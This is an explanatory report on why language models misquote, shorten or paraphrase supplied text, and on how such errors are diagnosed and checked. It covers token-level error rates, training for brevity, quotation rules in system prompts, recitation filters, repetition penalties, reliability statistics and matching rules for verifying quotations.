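Truncation and overrun are opposite errors, but both can come from a small margin. Raising every margin in the table by 0.5 would prevent the swapped word and the truncation, but the overrun would remain, and other quotations might run on too.

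Qwen3-8B's real margins followed this pattern. Most tokens it copied correctly had large positive margins. When it wrote a wrong token inside a span, the source's token had usually scored slightly below its rival. When it copied past the end of the span, the source's next token had usually scored slightly above its rival. The margins for these two errors overlapped, so the margin alone couldn't show whether the model should keep copying or stop.

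### Two recorded failures

Zhang, Gao and colleagues randomly picked the two slips traced in the previous section. Both happened where the margin fell below zero.

In the random key, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" and then copied the next characters correctly. An induction head that searched the key for "Ipv" would presumably have found nothing, because the model had produced that string by mistake. To continue correctly, the model must have used something else, perhaps the tokens before the error or its position in the key. This fits the mixture that Wen and colleagues propose, but one example is weak evidence.

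The model stopped quoting the laboratory procedure after one sentence. The procedure was a transfection, which puts genetic material into cells, and the missing sentence was "Control cells were transfected with empty vector." These cells were the comparison group and received the carrier without the gene under study. A scientist relying on the shortened quotation wouldn't learn that the experiment had this control, and nothing in the quotation would look wrong.

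Neither trace explains why the scores were so close.

### Why longer quotations are riskier

Even a very accurate model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer quotation. If the chance of an error at each token is e, and errors are independent, the chance of copying n tokens perfectly is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 40 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |
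| 0.1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 67% | 13% | under 0.01% |

At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a model will usually copy a 40-token sentence correctly but make at least one error in a 1,000-token passage. Testing only short quotations could therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be on longer passages.

The risk of error is concentrated where two tokens have nearly equal scores, and one wrong word can lead to more. The formula doesn't account for either effect. When errors cluster, perfect copies are more common than the average error rate implies. For example, if one copy in ten goes wrong from the first word and the other nine are perfect, nearly 10% of all tokens are wrong but 90% of the copies are perfect.

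*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* offers a way to test the formula. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, each with 28 digits (such as 56745205.12641613782888039275), and told them to write Python code containing every number exactly. A program then searched the code for each number.

At 100 numbers, 909 of the 2,200 runs were perfect, or 41%. At 300 and 500 numbers, no run was perfect.

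The formula can't explain this with a fixed error rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied every 100-number list perfectly in about 200 runs. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the guideline test, its true failure rate could still be up to about 1.5% per list. A 300-number list is three times as long, so at a fixed error rate the model should have copied at least 95% of those perfectly, but it didn't copy any of them perfectly.

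The share of numbers the models copied correctly also fell as the lists grew. For gpt-oss-120b, it dropped from 100% to 74% and then to 36%. With a fixed error rate, the share would have stayed about the same.

Errors also clustered in particular runs. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of them. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family, half of the runs at that length included at least 214 of the numbers, but a quarter included none.

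A limit on output length, rather than miscopying, may explain part of the collapse. The best gpt-oss-120b runs contained 269 numbers when the list had 300 and 271 when it had 500. The best gpt-oss-20b runs contained 265 and 259. An output limit would produce this pattern and would have made a complete list of 300 impossible, however accurately the models copied. Haque and colleagues also suspected such a limit, but they didn't have the output lengths to confirm it. It wouldn't explain the runs with no correct numbers, because a cut-off answer should still contain the start of the list.

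The models were reliable on short lists but not on long ones, and the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from copying errors. Lists of 28-digit numbers are also an extreme case, because the other digits in a number don't help to correct a wrong one, whereas grammar and meaning limit what can come next in a sentence.

### Why short clinical quotations do better

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had very different results in two of these studies, but the tasks were also different. It completed 56.03% of the contract items, while in Zhang and colleagues' guideline test it put an accurate quotation beside 97.6% of its claims.

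In the guideline test, the model could quote any continuous stretch of the cited section, so a quotation couldn't begin or end in the wrong place. In the contract test, the model had to reproduce entire clauses that someone else had chosen.

The clinical quotations were also short, at roughly 26 words or perhaps 35 tokens each, judging by Claude Opus 5's figures. The model wrote 1,065 quotations for 658 claims, a typical claim had about 35 words, and there were about 1.2 characters of quotation for each character of claim. At that length, the error rates in the table above would barely show unless they reached 0.1% or more.

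Claude Opus 5 made no copying errors in that run, which covered about 37,000 quoted tokens. If errors are independent, its true error rate was probably below 0.01% per token, by the same rule of thumb. At a rate of 0.01%, about one in ten 1,000-token passages would contain an error. The rate could be higher for long passages, since Haque and colleagues found that accuracy can fall as the output gets longer.

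The scoring also differed. A contract answer failed if any clause was wrong, while the guideline test scored each quotation separately and ignored capitalization. Both recorded failures would have passed under the guideline test's rules, because "Ipv" differs from "IPv" only in a capital letter and the first sentence of the transfection procedure is a continuous stretch of the article. The missing control sentence would have lowered the model's score only if the claim beside the quotation had mentioned the control cells. Even then, it would have counted as a lack of support, not as a misquotation.

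## Why do models paraphrase, shorten or omit citations when told not to?

A model that can copy a passage exactly may still write something else because its training, another instruction or a software setting favours a different output. Some providers restrict quotation, according to their documents, and experiments show that rewording a request can change the result a great deal. It is plausible that models misquote because developers trained them to be brief, but the evidence is indirect.

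### Training for short, fluent answers

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on answers rated by people or by a program that imitates their judgments. This makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that get high ratings.

Suppose a rater compares two replies about the lease. One quotes the tenant sentence in full, and the other puts "Tenants must give thirty days' written notice" in quotation marks. A rater who hasn't opened the lease can't tell that the second quotation is false, and may prefer it because it is shorter. Over many comparisons, such ratings would teach the model to reword quotations and end them early, shrinking the source margin wherever a plainer word or an early full stop was available.

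Haque and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why models failed to transcribe long lists of numbers. They argue that training rewards models for being helpful and concise, which may push them to summarise or restructure, but they didn't test this. People in Worledge and colleagues' study found rewritten answers more useful than quoted ones, which gives some support to the first half of the argument. A proper test would train two copies of one model, varying only how much the raters valued brevity, and then compare their quotations.

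In a different training experiment, Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave three small models extra training on correct copies, using 658 examples for contracts and 2,250 for random strings. The table shows the share of exact matches before and after one pass through the examples.

| Model | Contracts, before | Contracts, after | Random strings, before | Random strings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 90.1% | 53.6% | 56.0% |
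| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 96.5% | 67.2% | 90.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 98.6% | 42.8% | 98.0% |

The models could probably copy the legal clauses before training, since a few hundred examples are unlikely to have created that ability. They mostly had to learn what the task required, but that included the JSON format and where a clause ends, so the gains don't show that the models had previously shortened the clauses out of habit. Random strings require learning much less about the task, because the model has to copy the whole string. Qwen3-4B copied only six more of the 250 strings correctly after training, so its trouble with them looks more like a limit on its ability to copy.

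### Training that discourages copying

Some researchers deliberately train models to copy less. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They gave seven models arithmetic problems buried in long, mostly irrelevant text, and all seven copied more of the prompt into their reasoning as the text grew. At about 64,000 tokens, 53% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came verbatim from the prompt.

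DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to get more problems wrong when it copied heavily. It got 55% to 64% of the problems right when fewer than 40% of the runs in its reasoning were copies. As the share rose above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero.

Fang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a score determines which kinds become more likely. Their score was:

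reward = accuracy + α × (overlap with key evidence) − β × (overlap with other text)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α and β are the weights of the other two terms. If both weights are 0.5, a correct answer whose reasoning takes 20% of its runs from the evidence and 10% from elsewhere scores 1.05. If the share from elsewhere rises to 50%, the score falls to 0.85. Across five benchmarks, models trained this way scored up to 4.6 points higher on average than models trained on accuracy alone, and they copied less.

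This training could improve quotations because it rewards the model for reproducing the right passage, but the effect would depend on which text counts as evidence. For ordinary documents, the researchers cut the text into pieces of 1,024 characters and treated one to three of them as the evidence. If a cut fell in the middle of the tenant sentence, the model could earn reward for copying the duty and lose some for copying the exception. The experiment measured reasoning and final answers, so it doesn't directly show whether the training improves quotations.

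Developers also have a reason to train models not to recite copyrighted books from memory. Such training might also make models less likely to copy supplied text exactly, since they produce remembered and copied sentences by the same token-by-token process. This is only a proposal, and the guideline test counts against a strong version of it, because Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly copied every short passage from the medical associations' guidelines, which are published works.

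### Published rules against quoting

A provider can also discourage quotation in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the prompt that the Claude apps used for that model from 1 September 2026. The prompt tells the model not to reproduce "passages from books and articles, in whole or in part". After refusing such a request, the model is supposed to refuse reworded versions for the rest of the conversation.

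A lease is neither a book nor an article, so the rule doesn't cover it. Read literally, the rule does conflict with a scientist's request for one exact sentence from a journal article they pasted in, because it has no exception for text that the user supplies. For songs, it explicitly includes lines that the user pastes in and claims to have written. The system prompt is good evidence of what Anthropic told the model to do, but only a test could show how often Fable 5.1 refuses or paraphrases in this situation.

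Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the rule was new in Fable 5.1. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. He also tried a request that the prompt uses as an example, for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Fable 5.1 replied almost word for word as in the example. The model can clearly follow this part of its prompt very closely, although a request that matches the example is the easiest case.

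Rules differ even between models from one company. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) does not ban passages from books or articles. Both prompts tell the model to keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise". The Opus 5 prompt adds that Claude generally shouldn't quote the user's messages unless asked, because it can seem rude. A pasted lease is part of the user's message, so Claude may quote it when asked.

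### Limits on the length of a quotation

The published prompts are incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt doesn't mention, the model described further blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Willison had gone through leaked instructions for Claude's tools a year earlier, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), so there is good reason to believe such blocks exist.

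Users who have extracted hidden instructions from chat products report limits on quotation length. For GPT-5.5 Thinking in ChatGPT, the reported limit was 25 words from any one source, with exceptions for lyrics and Reddit. For Claude's web app, it was fewer than 15 words and one quotation per source, and for a page-reading tool in Anthropic's coding product, it was 125 characters. These figures come from users and a leak, and the companies may have changed them since.

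A length cap can change a quotation's meaning even when every quoted word is accurate. The tenant sentence has 20 words, and its first 14 are "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before leaving". A model that obeyed the 15-word rule could quote only those 14 words and omit the exception for unsafe buildings. The whole sentence would fit within the 25-word rule, and within the 125-character rule with two characters to spare.

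The reported caps cover web pages and other people's published work. A model might also apply them to a private document, but the reports don't show that it does.

Ordinary software can also shorten a quotation. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, each citation of a web page includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. A longer sentence would be incomplete in that field even if the model chose it well.

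### Which instruction takes priority

When a hidden cap on quotation length conflicts with a user's request for a full quotation, the model may be meant to follow the cap. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the order as OpenAI's platform rules first, then the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, default guidelines and untrusted text. Within one level, explicit instructions outrank implied ones and later instructions outrank earlier ones. Respect for creators' rights is a platform rule, so it outranks a user's request.

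Suppose a property company builds a lease assistant on an OpenAI model, with a system prompt that limits quotations to 15 words. If a tenant asks for the whole of a longer sentence, the model should still shorten it, because OpenAI's chain of command ranks the company's instructions above the tenant's.

If brevity is only a default, an explicit request from the user outranks it, so a model that shortened the sentence merely to be concise would be departing from OpenAI's order of priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a framework for how the company wants its models to behave, so the Spec is better evidence of the intended priority than of what a model does in a given conversation.

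### Filters that stop the answer

Google's Gemini has a filter that can stop an answer partway through. Google Cloud's *FinishReason*, which lists the reasons generation can stop, includes "recitation" for responses that the system has flagged for unauthorized citations.

Developers report that the filter stops answers about their users' private documents. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel describes a legal assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash, to which users upload their own contracts, leases and police reports. Its answers kept breaking off partway, and users saw only a generic error. In one case, the answer to a prompt of about 256,000 tokens stopped after 347 tokens. According to Google's error message, the text might resemble existing copyrighted works.

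A private lease can resemble a published one because lawyers reuse wording. Reused wording may also explain the problem Martin_Phee describes in *RECITATION just started out the blue*. The developer was processing freely available documents from the US Food and Drug Administration with an older Gemini model, and the filter named the source as a patent application, which the developer wasn't using. The same prompt had worked on 3,000 documents the day before.

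Repeating the request may not help. One developer tried the same prompt several times on private files and triggered the filter every time (*Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*).

In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas asked how to translate material from their own website. A reply said there was no way to bypass the recitation filter and suggested raising the temperature to make the output more creative. That may avoid a match with the source, but a verbatim quotation has to match it. If the source's words are already the model's most likely output, a low temperature could even make the filter more likely to act, because it makes an exact copy more likely.

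These posts are good evidence that the filter can block legitimate quotation, but they don't establish how often it does, since developers mostly post when something has gone wrong. The filter can cut a quotation short or remove it, but it doesn't change words, so it can't explain why a model writes "must" where the source has "shall".

### Penalties on repeated words

Developers can penalize tokens that have already appeared, which helps stop a model from repeating itself in a loop. The common repetition penalty divides a repeated token's logit by a number slightly above 1 (or multiplies it by that number if the logit is negative). Widely used open software counts the tokens in the prompt as repeated. If the prompt contains a lease to quote, the penalty therefore favors synonyms that appear nowhere in the lease over the lease's own words.

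Suppose the model has written "The tenant", and "shall" has a logit of 5.0 against 4.7 for "must". Without a repetition penalty, greedy decoding copies "shall". A penalty of 1.1 lowers "shall" to about 4.55 and leaves "must" at 4.7 if "must" hasn't appeared before, so the model writes "must" every time at temperature 0.

A token with a big lead usually stays ahead after the penalty, but the size of the logits matters as well as the gap between them. With logits of 12 and 8, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 to change the order. With logits of 20 and 16, the starting odds between the two tokens are the same as in the first case, but a penalty above 1.25 is enough.

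A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each time the token has appeared, usually counting only the model's own answer. At a penalty of 0.5, a model that has written "the" ten times has 5 subtracted from the logit of "the". If "the" would have led the next most likely token by 4, it now trails by 1, and the quotation loses a "the". The same quotation might have been exact at the start of the answer, before the count built up.

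The arithmetic is enough to prove that these penalties can cause misquotation even when the model would otherwise copy perfectly, but not to estimate how often they do so in practice. Many services leave the penalties off unless a developer turns them on, and users of ordinary chat apps normally can't see the setting.

### Limits on the length of an answer

When an answer reaches its output limit, a quotation at the end may be lost, which can look like deliberate abbreviation. Google Cloud's documentation lists a separate stop reason for answers that reach the maximum number of tokens set in the request.

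The number-copying test by Haque and colleagues shows how easily a software limit could be mistaken for a learned habit of abbreviating. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, never completed a list of 100 numbers, while Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, completed 94.5% of them. Mistral Large's best run contained 62 numbers when the list had 300 and 61 when it had 500. DeepSeek Coder V2, which also never completed a list of 100, reached 61 at both lengths. Stopping at nearly the same point on both lists suggests a software limit more than a habit of abbreviating, though the study couldn't confirm one.

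### Competing instructions and long conversations

A rule about citations is usually one of many instructions. The prompt in the guideline test, for example, also set rules for length, style and format. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it will follow all of them about 60% of the time when there are ten and about 36% of the time when there are twenty.

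Real instructions aren't independent, because following one can make another harder to follow. For example, a model may not be able to keep a quotation short and still support every point in a long claim. This conflict may be why GPT-4.1 mini quoted less accurately under the stricter clinical prompt, though longer passages are also harder to copy.

The citation rule can also make a model worse at the rest of the task, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the study of cancer trials. That result is clearer evidence that the two compete, because the researchers ran the same task with and without the rule.

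The citation rule may have less effect as an answer or a conversation gets longer. It stays in the context, but more and more text follows it. If the model has already written three claims without citations, that pattern makes a fourth more likely. Haque and colleagues also propose that earlier constraints lose influence during long outputs, and that the model stops tracking what it has finished. Their results fit this idea, but an output limit may account for part of them.

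Anthropic seems to think that models need help following instructions in long conversations. The published prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 mention a reminder that the company may attach to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. In his article on Claude 4, Willison observed that one can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do. On that reading, Claude must have drifted from its instructions often enough for Anthropic to respond. The reminder doesn't measure the drift, and it isn't specific to quotations.

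### The wording of the request

The effect of wording is much better established. Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same documents with four versions of the instruction, all at temperature 0. Two versions changed the wording and sentence structure, and one required the model to put its answer in labelled tags.

| Instruction | Contracts | Articles | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.31% | 77.24% | 80.35% |
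| First rewording | 14.89% | 77.93% | 71.18% |
| Second rewording | 16.31% | 55.86% | 89.52% |
| Answer inside tags | 16.31% | 73.79% | 89.08% |

With the second rewording, the model copied 31 fewer of the 145 articles correctly but 21 more of the 229 code blocks. No version was best for everything, so the experiment doesn't identify a wording that users should adopt, but it does show that testing a single prompt can give a misleading picture of how well a model copies.

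It is less clear why the wording mattered. The wording may have affected how the model identified the start and end of the passage, or one phrasing may have resembled training examples that called for an exact copy. The scores are consistent with both explanations. A larger model might be less sensitive to the wording.

The form of the data can also matter, although the evidence from Haque and colleagues is weaker because they changed several things at once. In one batch, they wrapped each number in a line of programming notation and asked only for variable declarations. In the other, they supplied plain numbers, asked for code to add them up and banned lists. Models copied all 100 numbers in 485 of 1,100 runs in the first batch and 424 of 1,100 in the second.

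### The packaging of the source

In *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, Jo (2026) describes a question-answering system in which a large model writes answers in advance and a very small one, MiniCPM5-1B, is supposed to repeat them to the user word for word. The small model did so in nine of nine trials when the stored answer was on a bare line after a marker, but in none of nine when the same answer was inside quotation marks or in a JSON field.

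Jo suggests that quotation marks and JSON make the model more likely to interpret, translate or summarise. The result is striking but very narrow. Jo used one model with about a billion parameters, compressed to fit on a laptop, and tested each format only nine times on the same content. Nine runs on one text are much weaker evidence than runs on nine different texts, especially if the output barely changes.

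The text being copied also made a difference. The model copied a varied answer of 232 tokens perfectly but failed on a repetitive one of 236 tokens, switching into Chinese and paraphrasing. It also changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of computer memory. Other researchers have also found that models have difficulty with repetitive strings, and a repetition penalty would produce the same pattern.

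Jo goes too far in calling the marker format a necessary condition for preserving facts, even within the conditions of the test. It may have been necessary for this answer and this model. Larger models can produce exact text inside a structured format, since Claude Opus 5 put more than a thousand accurate quotations inside the guideline test's markers. However, those markers were part of the model's output, whereas Jo varied the formatting around the input text.

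### How to find the cause

A user can separate many of these causes by keeping the document, question and model the same and changing one condition at a time. Developers should check the stop reason first, because it can identify a filter or a length limit without an experiment. They should also check which model answered because, according to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic's apps redirect some questions from Claude Fable to Opus 5, which has different rules.

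| Change only this | If the quotation becomes exact, suspect |
|---|---|
| Remove the app's system prompt | A hidden instruction |
| Replace the document with newly written text of similar length and style | A copyright rule or filter |
| Turn off the repetition and frequency penalties | A penalty on copied words |
| Ask for the quotation and nothing else | Competing instructions |
| Put the same document and request in a new conversation | Instructions that weakened, or an earlier refusal |
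| Reword the request | A misunderstanding of what to copy |
| Put the document between plain markers, without quotation marks or JSON | The packaging |

People who use a chat app can't remove its system prompt, but a developer can test the prompt's effect by sending the same request through the API twice, once without a system prompt and once with the one Anthropic publishes. This is a cleaner test than comparing the app with the API, because the app may also add search tools and other settings. It can't show the effect of instructions that Anthropic hasn't published.

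Another reason a new conversation can help is that some chat software shortens or drops old messages, so the document may no longer be in the context. To rule this out, the user can paste the document again into the old conversation.

To check for a cap on quotation length, the user can ask the model to quote sentences of 10, 14, 20 and 40 words. A cap should make quotations fail at about the same length every time, whereas ordinary copying errors become gradually more likely as sentences get longer. The sentences should be similarly difficult so that only their length varies.

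One attempt under each condition isn't enough to tell whether the change had an effect. If the original request fails in three of ten attempts and the changed one fails in none of ten, the difference could easily be chance. A drop from eight failures to one would be convincing.

If none of the changes helps, the cause may be the model's training or its ability to copy. The user can test this by asking the model to reproduce a string of random letters with as many tokens as the failed quotation. If it fails, it probably has trouble copying at that length. If it copies the letters perfectly but keeps rewording the lease, a learned preference for other wording is more likely, though the test can't show which stage of training produced it.

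## How does checking a model differ from checking rule-based software?

People diagnose a misquoting model by changing its input and watching what it writes, because nobody can find the cause by reading the model itself. They can check rule-based software more directly because it follows instructions that people wrote and can read.

Suppose a short program takes a clause number and a sentence number. Given 14 and 2, it finds clause 14 of the lease, splits it into sentences at each full stop, and prints the second one. Anyone who reads the code can prove that the output is an exact excerpt from the lease, because the program only prints text it has copied. The proof holds for every lease, including ones not yet written.

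The program can still print the wrong stretch of text. If the clause mentions "Smith Ltd.", the program may treat the full stop after "Ltd" as the end of a sentence and stop there. But a developer can run the program one step at a time, find the instruction responsible and add an exception for abbreviations. If the developer keeps that lease as a test, it will catch the fault if it comes back.

A model told to quote the sentence offers none of this. The instruction is just more input that shifts the probabilities of the next token. A developer with the model's files can search its billions of parameters and find no rule about quotations. Adding "never replace 'shall'" to the prompt may fix the quotation from the lease but cause errors elsewhere, as when one rewording improved Qwen3-8B's copying of code and worsened its copying of articles. The provider can also update the model or its hidden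 instructions, so a quotation that was exact last week may change even if the user does nothing differently.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar legal distinction. It defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its input how to generate an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The match is inexact because the Act also covers some systems that reason from knowledge experts encoded by hand.

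### What 300 clean tests show

Without a proof, a developer has to run the model many times and count the errors. Say it quotes correctly in 300 tests out of 300. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. A higher failure rate would make 300 clean tests even less likely, so statisticians put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate near 1%. For n clean tests, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

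Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine such trials, warns that finding no cases doesn't prove the drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to tests of quotations, because if the matching rule accepts a changed word, passing 300 tests puts no limit on how often the model changes words.

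The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the intended use, and that the system stays the same. These conditions have long been familiar in software engineering, and Zhao (2026) applies them to language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

Errors are often not independent, because several quotations come from one answer. If a model writes 30 answers with ten quotations each, and its errors tend to come in the same answer, the 300 quotations may carry little more information than 30 tests. The limit would then be nearly 10%. For Claude Opus 5's clean run in the guideline test, the limit of about 0.3% given earlier treats each quotation as a separate test. Counting its 222 answers instead gives a limit of about 1.4% of answers, which is the safer figure if errors within an answer might be related.

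Zhao argues that two people using the same system can face different failure rates because they ask for different things. Suppose a model misquotes one in 1,000 ordinary sentences but one in five table rows. A tenant who asks for table rows 1% of the time would get a misquotation in about 0.3% of requests. An accountant who asks for them half the time would get one in about 10%. If the 300 tests contained only ordinary sentences, the model would have a 74% chance of passing them all, and the accountant would still not know how often it misquotes table rows.

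For the same reason, results from tests designed to find faults can't be read as failure rates in normal use. Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which is designed to expose faults, from acceptance testing, which imitates normal use. Copying long strings of a's and b's is debug testing, while the guideline test is much closer to acceptance testing, at least for a clinician with similar questions.

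Updates also weaken the evidence, because the 300 tests measured a particular model with particular settings. After a change, the developer has to either argue that the old results still apply or run new tests. Conventional software has this problem too, but its developers can at least compare the old code with the new.

### Large programs and repeatable models

The lease program is tiny, so the comparison so far makes ordinary software look easier to check than it often is. Zhao cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A tester has almost no chance of finding any particular one of these faults. Removing a hundred of them would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A count of known bugs is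 therefore a poor guide to reliability, and engineers estimate failure rates for large conventional systems too.

Randomness doesn't explain the difference between the lease program and the model either. A model returns the same answer to the same prompt every time if the temperature is 0 and its arithmetic doesn't depend on other users' requests. But this repeatability only helps a user predict the answers to prompts that someone has already tried, not what the model will do with the next lease.

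Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found failures that were consistent but hard to predict. They changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. One problem was to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on a low reasoning setting, got nearly all versions of this problem right, but 82% of its failures came when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

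Taking the majority answer from many attempts removed stray errors and left the persistent ones. This shows that a model can reliably fail on a prompt that looks ordinary to a person. The test used arithmetic, so it doesn't show that misquotations cluster in the same way, although the near-ties between tokens described earlier would produce something similar.

Rare failures also take many runs to measure. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around ten million runs. They cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the inputs most likely to fail and then correcting for the bias this introduced. This worked because they could list every version of each problem, but nobody can list every lease.

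The lease program still has an advantage over both the model and the large IBM products, because anyone who reads its instructions can show with a short argument what it will output, even for inputs nobody has tried. Developers of large programs can sometimes isolate an important part and prove something about it. Researchers have found induction heads in language models, which explain a good deal about copying, but no one can use them to prove that a particular quotation will be exact.

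### Checking the quotation instead of the model

Fortunately, nobody has to predict the model to find out whether a finished quotation is exact. That depends only on two pieces of text, the quotation and the source, and a short rule-based program can compare them. The program can apply up to four rules, from strict to loose:

1. **Exact match.** Search the source for the quotation, character for character.
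2. **Normalised match.** Remove differences in formatting from both texts, then search again.
3. **Ordered fragments.** If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and check that the pieces occur in the source in the same order.
4. **Approximate match.** Find the stretch of the source that is closest to the quotation, and score how similar the two are.

Zhang and colleagues used the first three rules in the guideline test. For the second rule, their program ignored capitals, spacing and the style of dashes and quotation marks, and removed the guidelines' reference numbers, list bullets and table markup. Most of these changes are safe in a clinical guideline but a little riskier in a contract, where "Building" may be a defined term and "building" may not.

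For the fourth rule, programmers often use edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A simple similarity score is:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The tenant sentence has 123 characters. The table shows the results for some altered versions of it, with similarity measured against the closest-matching passage in the lease.

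| Change to the tenant sentence | Exact match | Normalised match | Similarity | Effect on the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | 100% | None |
| Line break instead of a space | Fail | Pass | 99.2% | None |
| "30" for "thirty", and no comma | Fail | Fail | 94.3% | None |
| "must" for "shall" | Fail | Fail | 95.9% | None |
| "may" for "shall" | Fail | Fail | 96.7% | Notice becomes optional |
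| "even" for "except" | Fail | Fail | 96.7% | Notice is required even if the building is unsafe |
| "safe" for "unsafe" | Fail | Fail | 98.4% | The exception covers the wrong buildings |
| "written" left out | Fail | Fail | 93.5% | A phone call seems to be enough |
| Ends after "leaving", with no full stop | Pass | Pass | 100% | The exception is gone |

A threshold of 90% would accept every row. Raising it doesn't help, because a harmful change can score higher than a harmless one. The harmless version with "30" scores 94.3%, while the version that requires notice only when the building is unsafe scores 98.4%, since turning "unsafe" into "safe" takes only two deletions. Any threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second. "May" also scores higher than "must", because it shares a letter with "shall" in a position that raises the score.

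Other similarity formulas give different numbers, but any score that counts characters will treat a small change as a small problem.

Comparing meanings by computer isn't reliable either. In *CoVeGAT*, Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues (2025) tried a method that turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then measures how close the lists are. It misjudged 18 of 500 items. The recurring causes included changing "42 million" to "41 million" and swapping cause and effect inside a long sentence. This was a small workshop study that used an older and fairly crude representation of meaning, so a newer method would probably catch more, but the approach has the same weakness as edit distance.

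An approximate match can still show a person where to look. Griffin wrote a script, qChecker, that scores each quotation and shows in colour how it differs from the closest passage. When Griffin ran it on quotations that Claude had taken from a research paper, the colours made it obvious that Claude had silently corrected the paper's "fine-turning" to "fine-tuning". A threshold would have hidden this change of a single letter in a 28-word quotation.

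### Gaps in the matching rules

The rule for ellipses also has loopholes. For example, the quotation "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice … within fourteen days of the tenant leaving" takes its second half from the next sentence of the lease, which is about the deposit. Both halves appear in the lease in the right order, so the quotation passes, although it gives the tenant a deadline that doesn't exist. Requiring the pieces to come from one sentence would prevent this splice, but an ellipsis could still leave out the word "except".

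Zhang and colleagues' program also ignored any piece shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer pieces remained. As they describe the rule, it would accept "The tenant shall … not … give the landlord written notice", because the program would find the two longer pieces in the lease and never look for "not". There is no sign that any model produced a quotation like this, and the loophole can't have affected the main results much. The ellipsis rule passed 7.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations and no more than 2.1% of any other model's. But a developer who reuses the rule should check every piece, however short.

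Even an exact match proves little when the quotation is very short, because a phrase like "the tenant" occurs throughout a lease. The first eight words of the tenant sentence also open the sentence about damage in clause 9. A checker should therefore search the clause the citation names and, where the same words occur more than once, show the reader which occurrence the citation points to.

A check can also reject an exact quotation. Griffin mentions several causes in PDF files, including mistakes by the software that reads scanned pages, words hyphenated across lines, and sentences that run across columns or pages. If the PDF's text contains "land-" at the end of one line and "lord" on the next, a search for "landlord" finds nothing. Checking against the same extracted text that the model received avoids some of these false alarms, but a quotation can then pass while repeating a scanning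 error.

These are ordinary software faults. A developer can find the rule responsible, change it and rerun the old cases without knowing how the model works. With the strictest rule, developers also don't need the rule of three to estimate how often quotations fail, because the program checks every quotation that reaches a reader. They decide separately what to do with a failed quotation, such as asking the model again or inserting the source's own text.

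### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they are relevant. An assistant could answer the question about notice correctly but quote the sentence about the deposit, and the quotation would still pass.

A match also does not show that the quotation is complete. The last row of the table and Claude Opus 5's accurate but insufficient quotations in the guideline test are examples.

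Fair selection is even harder to check, because the missing evidence may be pages away. Suppose clause 31 of a lease limits clause 14 to tenants who have lived in the building for at least six months. An assistant could quote clause 14 accurately, in full and on the right subject, and still give a new tenant the wrong advice. Comparing the quotation with clause 14 can't reveal the error, so someone has to search the rest of the lease for exceptions.

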